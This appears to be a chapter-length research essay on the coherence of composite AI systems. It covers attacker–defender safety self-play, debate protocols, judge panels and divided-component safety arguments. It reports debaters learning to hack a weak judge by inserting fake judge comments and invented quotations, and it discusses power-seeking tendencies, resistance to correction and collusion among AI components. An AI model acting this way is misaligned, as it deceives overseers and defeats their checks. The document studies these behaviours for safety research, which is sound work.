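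A similar division applies to games with a fixed list of actions. In *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games*, Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski (2024) split each game into a potential part and a *harmonic* part. In a harmonic game, the players' possible gains and losses from switching actions add up to zero for every combination of actions. They studied players who continuously shift towards actions that have worked well, and found that in harmonic games almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. Matching pennies is harmonic, but some zero-sum games are not.

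A small penalty for moving away from zero can turn circling into convergence. If the xy game adds a penalty of kx²/2 for player 1 and ky²/2 for player 2, the pair spirals inwards when the step size η is less than 2k/(1 + k²), which is about 0.2 for k = 0.1. Balduzzi and colleagues' *symplectic gradient adjustment* creates the same inward pull without changing the losses, by using A to work out the direction of rotation. They tested it on a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces imitations of real data and a discriminator tries to distinguish them from the real data. On a test problem, ordinary simultaneous descent failed completely, while the adjusted version converged quickly.

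Letcher and colleagues point out that when there is no single function to descend, there is also no obvious measure of progress. In a generative adversarial network, the two losses are a poor guide to image quality. Developers face the same difficulty when they train language models against each other.

### Training an attacker against a defender

Developers often make a language model safer by collecting prompts that cause it to misbehave and training it to handle them, so each round of attacks targets a model that is about to change. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead trained attack and defence together, using a system called Self-RedTeam. One model plays both roles. It attacks by disguising a harmful request or making a harmless one look suspicious, then answers that request as the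 defender. A separate model scores the answer, and the main part of the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's.

Liu and colleagues proved that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely, as judged by the scoring model. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. The defender could always refuse, so its equilibrium score is at least zero. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would switch to it and push the defender below zero, so no such prompt can exist. They accept that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach.

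A defender that faced only harmful requests could win by refusing everything. Self-RedTeam therefore includes harmless requests and rewards the attacker for provoking a needless refusal. Because the defender is trained only to win, this rule is its only incentive to be useful. In tests on models that already had safety training, Self-RedTeam cut the success rate of attacks by up to 95 per cent. Its attacks were also about 18 per cent more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, whose attacks drifted towards a few themes such as disinformation campaigns.

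*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that strict opposition makes the attacker's task too easy. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. The paper's system, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. Both players do badly if the defender produces gibberish, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The attacker and defender are also separate models, since a model that can write harmful attacks is not a safe defender. The resulting defender resisted strong attacks better than earlier defended models.

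Paulus and colleagues also argue that their game has only one equilibrium, because the defender's best reply to a prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends it. The defender could then learn the best reply to each prompt once, and the attacker could settle too. However, the defender sees only the prompt, not the request behind it. Suppose the same ambiguous prompt can disguise either a harmful request or a harmless one. If the attacker uses it mostly for harmful requests, the defender should refuse. The attacker then does better to use it for harmless requests, so the defender should start complying, and the attacker should switch back, as in matching pennies.

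Two features of AdvGame should dampen such a cycle. A penalty, much like k in the xy game, discourages each model from moving away from its original version. The training examples also come from moving averages of the two models instead of their latest versions, which Paulus and colleagues found made training considerably more stable.

### Prover-estimator debate

Since debaters only try to win, the judge and the rules have to steer them towards the truth. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addresses a trick that earlier rules allowed. Suppose a debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two very large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. A quick test shows that a factor exists, but neither debater can find it. The honest debater therefore knows that one of the claims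 is false but cannot tell which one to challenge.

Under the new rules, one debater, the prover, breaks its answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true. The prover chooses a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks it down further. The estimator then gives probabilities for the new subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the chosen subclaim. If this differs from the old estimate in the direction the prover named, the prover wins an amount proportional to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses that amount. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the new estimates. The prover also gets a small opening reward if the estimator's first estimate favours its answer.

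Under these rules, the prover gains little from the trick. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, and the estimate for that one will be only slightly wrong.

The protocol's guarantee requires arguments to be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has a small probability of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most ρ times larger. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. Reversing the majority would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If a proof has 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100, because an error in any one of them ruins the proof. An honest prover whose only arguments are unstable will lose, even if both debaters know that the prover is right.

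The equilibrium in question is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then responds to it. If both sides are within α of their best possible payoffs, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, provided that

α < ε/ρ^(d+1)

where d is the number of levels in the argument. The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim, and the argument must be stable, on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 0.02, the guaranteed accuracy is above 90 per cent. To get it, each side must come within 0.00008 of its best payoff, in a game where the largest reward in any round is 1. The other two conditions can each fail on no more than about 8 questions in 100,000. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step.

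The guarantee does not apply to debaters who are further from equilibrium than this, and training may not bring them closer. In the xy game, the payoff at equilibrium is zero, but for players circling at a distance of 1 it swings between −½ and ½ for ever. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* assumes a training method that converges. It proves that for any prover, however dishonest, some estimator keeps the prover's average payoff low unless the prover's answers are correct. But the proof builds this estimator using the correct answers, which nobody has during training. The prover's payoff can in theory show whether training has worked, but while the estimator is still learning, a high payoff could also mean that a dishonest prover has a weak opponent.

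### Training debaters against a weak judge

Experiments can show what happens before equilibrium. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. As "Alice", the model solves a problem. As "Bob", it criticises the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges eight times whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. The judge is not trained, and the training does not use the correct answers. For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice without Bob and, separately, with an answer checker in place of the judge.

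| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice and the judge | 72.6% |
| Alice, Bob and the judge | 74.7% |
| Alice and an answer checker | 77.3% |

The gain in peak accuracy was small, but the gap between the two methods widened as training went on. Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, she did this in about 90 per cent of her solutions, and her rewards rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge's reliability held roughly steady for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who have no correct answers to check against need this stability, because they cannot tell when to stop training.

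The rewards shaped the debaters more than their instructions did. In one version of the prompt, the researchers told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them anyway because he scored only when Alice lost. When they told Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode that instruction too, and she reached nearly the same peak accuracy as without it.

The researchers had to adjust the rules to get these results. In early trials, Bob could write as much as he liked. His critiques grew longer, the judge favoured long critiques, and Bob won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also kept Bob from explaining subtle errors fully. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, Bob invented quotations and falsely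 accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply to Bob made up for part of the damage.

Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycling by having each debater play against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Alice improved for about the first 40 per cent of training and Bob for about the first 25 per cent, after which neither gained consistently. Players who circle, as in the xy game, would keep gaining against their opponent's recent versions, so the test is fairly good evidence that this pair settled. The result may not carry over to other pairs, because Alice and Bob shared one set of weights and the researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. They also mention a similar study by Wells and colleagues, on an easier set of problems, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

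### Human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) kept the debaters fixed and varied the judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, each making three speeches of up to 100 words. The judges were 507 people and several weaker AI models. About half the people began with a false belief about the general topic. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true.

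Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, a statistically significant gain. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The contrast favours debate, but the debate group happened to start well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be a return to normal. When the researchers combined the votes of several people after a debate and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

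Results varied among the AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5. The debaters and rules were the same for every judge, so the differences came from the judges. However, the debaters had not been trained to persuade any of these judges, and the results of Kenton and colleagues suggest that such training would make judging harder.

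### Discussion among agents with the same goal

Researchers also use the word "debate" for a cooperative procedure in which several AI agents answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and then vote. The agents have no opposed goals, and there is no judge. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked whether the discussion adds anything to the vote.

They modelled each agent as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. An agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. It then adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it has seen, including its own. Suppose five agents each start with three balls for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five answers will be correct, and each urn will then hold six correct balls out of ten, so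 the share is still 0.6. A round with five correct answers raises the share to 0.8, and a round with none lowers it to 0.3, but the expected share never changes.

A process is a *martingale* if its expected next value always equals its current value. Choi and colleagues proved that an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale whenever it equals the average belief of the agents it listens to. On average, the discussion then moves neither towards the truth nor away from it. It is also path dependent, because early answers, given when the urns hold few balls, have the most influence.

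Discussion can even make the final vote worse. Before discussion, the five agents in the example answer independently, and a majority is correct with probability 0.683. After one round, they have all added the same balls, so they tend to be right or wrong together. The probability of a correct majority, averaged over the possible outcomes of that round, falls to 0.667, although each agent is still right 60 per cent of the time.

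Choi and colleagues tested two small models on seven benchmarks, with five agents built on the same model. These were the average accuracies:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the advantage of voting over two rounds of discussion comes almost entirely from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99 per cent and discussion 76. On the other six benchmarks the two were about equal on average. For Llama, voting did better on five of the seven. Choi and colleagues also tried making agents keep any answer that matched the previous majority. This raised Qwen's accuracy after two rounds to 76.3 per cent, still slightly below voting alone. Making agents keep any correct answer raised accuracy above 80 per cent,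 but that requires knowing the answers in advance.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, replied that the procedure lacks two features of good human discussion, varied opinions and honest statements of confidence. To add variety, they collected ten answers to each question and started the discussion with the five that differed most. For Qwen, this raised the chance of at least one correct starting answer from 79 to 91 per cent. The discussion that follows is still a martingale. Selecting for variety can also dilute a correct majority. If eight of the ten answers are correct and the other two are wrong in different ways, the selected five contain only three correct ones. On the full MMLU benchmark, both models did worse with discussion from varied starting answers than with a simple vote.

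Confidence does change the expected result. Suppose the agents in the urn example are more confident when they are right, so each correct answer adds 1.5 balls and each wrong answer adds 0.5. After a round with three correct answers and two wrong ones, the share of correct balls is 7.5/10.5, or 0.71. Zhu and colleagues proved that belief in the correct answer rises on average as long as confident answers are more often correct. It would fall if confident answers were more often wrong. Language models tend to be overconfident, so the researchers trained the agents to state their confidence accurately and to take account of each other's confidence.

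With both changes, Qwen scored 93.2 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 90.8 for a vote and 84.7 for ordinary discussion. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama scored 35.2 per cent, compared with 29.0 for a vote. But training explains much of the GPQA gain, because agents trained only to pick the best answer, with varied starting answers but no reward for accurate confidence, scored 35.0. The vote also used untrained models, so the comparison does not separate the effects of discussion and training.

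Variety also mattered when the AI judges in Carro and colleagues' study discussed their verdicts in panels. The researchers instructed some judges to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one. In panels that mixed different models and personas, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent after discussion. In panels of seven copies of one model, it fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent. Judges in the minority on mixed panels gave up a wrong answer 27.8 per cent of the time and a correct one 11.1 per cent of the time. On the single-model panels, they gave up a wrong answer 8.6 per cent of the time and a correct one 16.5 per cent of the time.

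## When combining components increases coherence

Combining components can also make a system more coherent. This depends largely on whether the components differ by chance or in their goals. When copies of one model vote on an exam question, they have the same goal and their answers differ only because of random sampling, so averaging cancels much of the difference. But if three reviewers want different plans, repeated voting will not remove their disagreement.

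Suppose that, in the model of noisy choice from the first section, a system's values for two outcomes have means that differ by 1, and each value has a variance of 1. The system picks the outcome with the higher mean 76 per cent of the time. If nine copies of the system report their values independently and we compare the averages, each variance falls to 1/9 and the outcome with the higher mean is picked 98 per cent of the time.

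Adding reviewers who disagree can instead make a cycle more likely. Suppose each reviewer on a panel holds one of Condorcet's three rankings, picked at random. The majority preferences of a panel of three form a cycle with probability 2/9. In a very large panel, about two thirds of the reviewers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, so a cycle is almost certain.

The cycles, gaps and shifting rankings that votes, vetoes and markets produce all come from conflicts of this kind. Contradictory votes on connected claims are a partial exception, because judges who all want the truth can still produce them.

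### Averaging repeated answers

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues measured the benefit of averaging a model's responses. They collected 320 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each response gave a probability for every answer option. They averaged these probabilities in ensembles of up to 32 responses and compared ten non-overlapping ensembles of each size.

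Their measure compares each response with the model's average response to the same question. Bias is the distance from the average response to the correct answer, and variance is the typical distance from a single response to the average. With squared distances, the expected error is exactly bias² + variance. The paper's main version of the measure replaces squared distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The researchers found similar patterns with both. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error.

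The variance of an ensemble of size E fell in proportion to 1/E, as theory predicts for independent samples, while the bias stayed the same. If variance makes up half of a single response's error, an ensemble of 32 cuts the total error by slightly less than half, and variance makes up only 3 per cent of the error that remains. On questions where the model leans towards a wrong answer, a large ensemble gives that wrong answer more reliably than a single copy does.

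Hägele and colleagues consider ensembling impractical for agents that act in the world, because an agent usually cannot reset its surroundings and try again. An agent could still put each action to a vote before taking it, but this would require many more model calls.

### A disputed measure

The paper is better known for its results on single models. Error-incoherence rose when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, but its relation to model size was mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones.

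Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, object that the measure counts almost all of a model's error as variance whenever its most common answer is right. In the experiments on model size, each response was a single letter. The score for one question is then roughly

(1 − pₘ)/(1 − p_c)

where pₘ is the share of responses that give the most common answer and p_c is the share that give the correct one. If the most common answer is correct, the two shares are equal and the score is about 1, however rarely the model slips. Graham and colleagues ran the paper's own code on invented sets of nine responses:

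| The nine responses | Score |
|---|---|
| Eight correct, one wrong | 1.000 |
| One correct, eight giving the same wrong answer | 0.125 |
| Four correct, three giving one wrong answer, two giving another | 0.997 |
| Three for each of the three possible answers | 0.940 |

The first two rows describe equally consistent models, but one scores eight times as high as the other.

Adding up over many questions does not remove the problem. Suppose two models each answer ten questions ten times. The weaker model gives the same wrong answer to five questions every time and errs twice on each of the other five. It departs from its usual answer 10 times and makes 60 errors, so it scores 10/60, or about 0.17. The stronger model errs once on each of five questions and gets everything else right. It departs from its usual answer only 5 times, but those are its only errors, so it scores 5/5, or 1. A model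 can therefore look less coherent because it has become more accurate.

Graham and colleagues reanalysed the data for three model families with four other measures, including how often two responses to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. These results contradict the claim that larger models are less consistent on hard questions, at least for these families.

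The ensembling result does survive. It used probabilities instead of single letters, and the fall in variance follows from the arithmetic of averaging.

The finding about longer reasoning is also better supported than the one about size. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, calls it extremely robust, while *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle it. Harder questions take longer to answer, so a simple comparison of long and short answers partly compares hard questions with easy ones. But Hägele and colleagues also split the responses to each question at their median length, and the longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence and nearly the same accuracy. When responses are single letters, total error depends only on accuracy, so a larger share of variance here means that the responses were more scattered. This doesn't show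 that long reasoning causes scatter, because a model may reason for longer on attempts that have already gone wrong.

Part of the dispute was about the word "coherence". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a broken model which always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent by the paper's measure. In the discussion below the post, the researchers agreed that the word had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, a term that fits what the ensembling experiment improved.

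### Juries that share their mistakes

Condorcet, who described the voting cycle, also gave the classic argument for large panels. His *jury theorem* concerns an odd number of voters who choose between a right and a wrong answer. If they err independently and each is right with the same probability above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. When each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 73 per cent of the time with nine voters and about 98 per cent with 101. As with ensembles, this is because the share of correct votes varies around 60 per cent with a variance proportional to 1/n, so in a large group it rarely falls below half. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority of a large group is almost certainly wrong.

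AI judges do not err independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. On 1,000 items, the panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. The majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time if the judges had erred independently, with the same individual error rates on items of similar difficulty.

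To express this as a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their average vote varies as much as that of

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18 effective votes. However many judges one adds, the number cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, unless the new judges are less correlated with the others. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

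Across four datasets, the best stable method of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Using different companies' models did not solve the problem either, since the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

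Some of these items are ambiguous, so the majority of annotators may sometimes be wrong. Ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed. Newer models may share fewer errors, though Kohli's findings give no reason to assume so.

Shared errors make the panel less accurate, but they do not make it incoherent. A panel of nine identical judges would be as coherent as a single judge and wrong just as often. In the terms of Hägele and colleagues, an error that every judge makes is bias, and averaging removes only variance.

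*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) studied the same problem with 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models approved or rejected claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. Repeated samples from one model were nearly identical, with a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority vote of three such samples was hardly better than one sample. This is compatible with the 1/E result for o4-mini, because averaging removes a model's scatter at the expected rate even if there is little scatter to remove.

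Models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Li and Hai measured this between the hidden scores that they assume lie behind each vote, so the figure isn't comparable with Kohli's 0.391. In their model, if each agent is right with probability p and the correlation is ρ, an infinitely large majority still errs with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, that is about 14 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent.

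Correlated errors also make vetoes a weaker safeguard. Suppose five agents each approve a bad proposal a quarter of the time, and any of them can block it. If they err independently, all five approve it about once in a thousand times. If their errors are perfectly correlated, all five approve it a quarter of the time. Li and Hai therefore set the number of required approvals based on how harmful each kind of mistake is and on the measured correlations. On new items, this reduced losses by 15.7 per cent compared with simple majorities. Most of the reduction came from weighing the harm of each kind of mistake, and less than a fifth came from modelling the correlations.

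### Results that one copy cannot give

Combining copies of one model can do more than cancel out their noise if a designer gives the copies different goals. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) examines when combining such copies produces an output that no single reward could elicit from one copy.

To adapt one of their examples, suppose a designer wants a reading list with five papers on economics and five on computer science, but can only reward a model for the amount of each subject in its list. A paper that mixes the two subjects counts as 0.6 of a paper towards each. The desired list scores 5 for each subject, while ten mixed papers score 6 for each, so any reward that rises with these scores favours the mixed papers. If the designer instead rewards one copy of the model only for economics and another only for computer science,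 each produces a list of papers on its own subject. The designer can then take half of each list to get the desired one.

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan proved that aggregation can extend the range of outputs in this way only through three mechanisms. First, it can include material that a copy left out, as with the reading list. Second, it can produce something that no copy can produce. For example, if every copy mixes some invented papers in with the real ones, but the copies invent different papers, keeping only the papers that appear on two lists removes the inventions. Third, it can move away from a limit that a copy had reached, such as the largest share of irrelevant papers the copy can include. An aggregation rule that does none of these things does not extend the range of outputs, however poorly the designer controls the rewards.

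The two specialists pursue different goals, but their combined list fits a simple goal that neither has, much as the actor and critic together pursue a reward that neither pursues alone. The designer settled the specialists' conflict in advance by fixing each copy's share of the list.

### A team of rivals

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran et al., 2026) makes the stronger claim that opposition between components is itself a source of coherence. It describes a system of more than 50 agents for financial analysis. A planner breaks a request into steps and sets the criteria for success, and a person approves the plan. Other agents then write and run code. Critics, often built on another company's model, check the results against those criteria, and each can veto them. After a veto, the agents try again. If they keep failing, or if the critics'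 objections contradict each other, the system turns to a person.

Of 522 working sessions, 130 passed the critics at the first attempt and 351 passed after corrections. Users rejected the results of the remaining 41, so the success rate was 92.1 per cent. On one task, matching nine invoices to a list of expenses, the team was right in 18 of 20 trials and a single agent in 6 of 10.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. With so few trials, the difference on the invoice task could be due to chance. In the working sessions, any error that the user missed counted as a success, and nobody checked how many of the rejected drafts had been correct. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues multiply the rates at which errors got past each stage, assuming that the stages are independent, and note that the product matches the 7.9 per cent of sessions that users rejected. The match is not evidence of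 independence, because they calculated each rate from the sessions that remained after the previous stage, so the product would be 41/522, or 7.9 per cent, either way. Kohli's results suggest that models from different companies can still miss the same errors.

The paper defines coherence as "the quality of forming a unified whole" and applies the term to output that satisfies every stakeholder at once. This is closer to reliability than to having one stable ranking of outcomes. None of the paper's tests checks for cycles, gaps or reversals in such a ranking. A suitable test would give the team the same choice in several forms, for instance with the options reordered, and check whether its decisions are consistent.

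The team may well be fairly coherent in the stricter sense too, but more because its members agree than because they oppose each other. They all work to criteria that the planner set and a person approved. The critics check different things, and Vijayaraghavan and colleagues never saw one approve what another rejected, so their vetoes act as a series of filters. The vetoes that created gaps in earlier examples let each reviewer defend its preferred plan, whereas these critics only judge whether the work meets the criteria.

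Filters alone do not give the team a complete ranking. If two drafts would both pass, the team delivers whichever it produces first, so its output is path dependent. If one critic demanded every detail and another demanded a single page, the team might be unable to produce a draft that passes. The system would then turn to a person, who would supply the missing preference.

### Several rankings in one model

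A single model can behave like a committee. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare pairs of items within each of four 50-item sets. Depending on the set, the models had to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. They saw every pair in both orders and under four wordings.

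Some of the choices formed cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain such results, using a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. Under this condition, if a model picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates. The models broke this condition more often than chance would allow, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

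This rules out a single ranking whose noise is the same for every item, but not the model of Mazeika and colleagues, in which some outcomes are noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have average values of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 15.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The system then picks A over B 60 per cent of the time, B over C 84 per cent and A over C only 69 per cent. This breaks the condition even though the system has a single ranking, with A above B and B above C. A true cycle, in which each option beats the next more than half the time, is stronger evidence because that model cannot produce one.

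Chawla and colleagues explain the inconsistencies as a mixture of several consistent rankings. Each time the model answers, it draws one of these rankings, with fixed probabilities, and chooses by it with some noise. This is a random dictatorship with a new draw for every question. If a model drew each of Condorcet's three rankings a third of the time, it would pick A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

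The researchers tested this on held-out pairs, and the mixture usually predicted the choices at least as well as a single ranking. But it did not explain the inconsistencies in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task. In those cases, the best fit put essentially all the weight on one ranking, although the inconsistencies were also greater than equal noise would allow.

The rankings in a mixture need not represent goals. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, 41st among the 50 cities in its main ranking and third in two others, which together had 41 per cent of the weight. The rankings differed because the model was uncertain about Denver's size, not because it had conflicting goals. On moral questions, the rankings could be closer to rival values. Human answers to the same dilemmas split mainly into a ranking that favoured children and pregnant women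 and a smaller one that favoured people of high status, such as doctors and executives.

Forced choices can also create apparent conflicts where a model merely has no preference. Graham and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o chose the neutral answer in every comparison once that option was available. They therefore wrote 175 clear questions on which indifference was unlikely, let models answer each one freely 20 times, and had another model sort the answers into incompatible positions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question, with rare positions given less weight. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4. When asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities.

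Graham and colleagues suspect that the original model's tendencies remain active alongside the new ones, making the retrained model something like a mixture. In models they had trained on politically slanted answers about economics, adding an equal amount of ordinary data restored consistency. But the insecure-code model also became worse at school mathematics, so general damage may explain part of its behaviour.

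### Inferring parts from behaviour

A cycle in a system's choices can show that they did not come from a single ranking with independent noise, but it does not show how they were produced. McGarvey's construction can match any pattern of pairwise majorities with a large enough group of consistent voters, so some mixture of rankings can always describe which option usually wins in each pair. Finding such a mixture is therefore not evidence that the system contains components that act as voters. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge this and say only that their models behave "as if" they had several rankings.

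Even knowing exactly how often a system makes each choice can be insufficient to identify its components. If a system compares three options two at a time and picks each option in a pair half the time, it might be tossing a coin, switching between one ranking and its reverse, or drawing from all six possible rankings.

A system's answers within one conversation can show whether they come from a single ranking. Suppose a system picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. If it draws one of Condorcet's rankings at the start of a conversation and keeps it, its three answers in that conversation will never form a cycle. If it decides each pair separately with a weighted coin, they will form a cycle in a third of conversations. Chawla and colleagues modelled each comparison as a separate draw, so their data cannot distinguish these two cases. The test is weaker for language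 models because they can see their earlier answers and may try to stay consistent with them.

Coherent behaviour is also a poor guide to whether a system's parts have goals of their own. The actor and critic behave exactly like a single agent until someone freezes the critic's estimates, and majority voting by people with single-peaked preferences produces a coherent ranking. To find out whether the parts have their own goals, researchers have to examine or alter the system's internals, for example by testing a component alone or by changing one component's reward and seeing which choices this affects.

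## Whether a less coherent composite is safer

Many accounts of catastrophic AI describe a system that pursues one goal for years, gathering resources and resisting correction along the way. A composite with no such goal looks less threatening, which suggests an argument for building AI from parts that disagree:

1. A composite of opposed or divided components has no single stable goal.
2. The gravest dangers come from systems that pursue one goal over long periods.
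3. Building AI from opposed or divided components therefore lowers the danger.

### What Drexler claims

The engineer Eric Drexler made the fullest case for something like this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many services, such as translation, design and the development of further services, instead of one all-purpose agent. He rejected the common assumption that a system of rational AI agents must itself act as a single agent, calling the case for it "extraordinarily weak". There is no standard way to add up the agents' utilities, and competing agents can reach results that all of them would prefer to change. An outsider can also consult one agent and then its competitor, which is impossible if the two are one agent.

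His conclusion is more modest than the argument above. He wrote that systems of rational agents "need not" maximise a utility function, so some might. He also warned that coupled services could develop risky agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

His case for safety also rests more on goals being limited in time and scope than on incoherence. A translation program may be perfectly coherent, but its task ends with the text it is given, so it has no reason to gather resources.

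In a later essay on what he calls the open agency model, Drexler described how these parts could handle large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Some models propose plans, others criticise them, and specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps with budgets and deadlines. In his *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), people choose the plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems.

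An organisation of this kind could be quite coherent while it works on a project. If people choose a plan and revise it for good reasons, one goal predicts what the whole organisation does. But that goal comes from outside the AI components and ends with the project. Drexler wants to divide the power to plan, choose and act, which does not require the organisation to choose inconsistently. He says the structure can make imperfect alignment techniques more effective and failures less catastrophic, but he still expects dangerous agents to be among the threats.

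### Steady pressure without a single goal

A composite can lack a utility function and still consistently pursue one goal. Suppose the three reviewers whose majorities form a cycle now rank plans first by how much computing power each gives the system, and use their old rankings only to break ties. The majorities still cycle among plans that give equal power, so no utility function fits the panel's choices. But the panel will unanimously swap any plan for one that gives more power, and it will never swap back. A dealer who demanded computing power for each swap could not exploit the cycle, because every reviewer would refuse. Giving each reviewer a veto would not stop the panel from choosing plans that give more power, since no reviewer would veto one.

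This case matters because agents with very different goals may want the same means. A system can reach almost any long-term goal more easily if it stays in operation, improves its abilities and acquires resources. Drexler accepts that AI services would together tend to advance these aims even if no agent pursued them, much as firms in an economy do when they protect their software and compete for income. He calls such tendencies *tropisms*, and argues that treating them as the will of a single agent would be like attributing a will to an ecosystem.

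The distinction is sound and rules out some dangers, since a tropism cannot conceal a plan or wait for a better moment to act. But it can still exhaust a resource, and blocking one component does little if the others continue. So the first premise holds for many composites only in the sense that they have no *complete* goal. Division among the components would reduce this danger only if they used different means as well as pursuing different ends. Drexler suggests weakening the shared pressure by training AI systems with objectives that penalize resource use and side effects.

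### Components that work around the rule

An aggregation rule keeps components divided only if they follow it, and components with opposed tasks may gain more by colluding. Drexler argues that designers can readily prevent this. He says collusion is harder when there are many varied actors, each makes only one decision, they can't see what the others do and know little about the wider situation, and a single defector can expose them. The 2025 version adds that limits on communication also make collusion harder.

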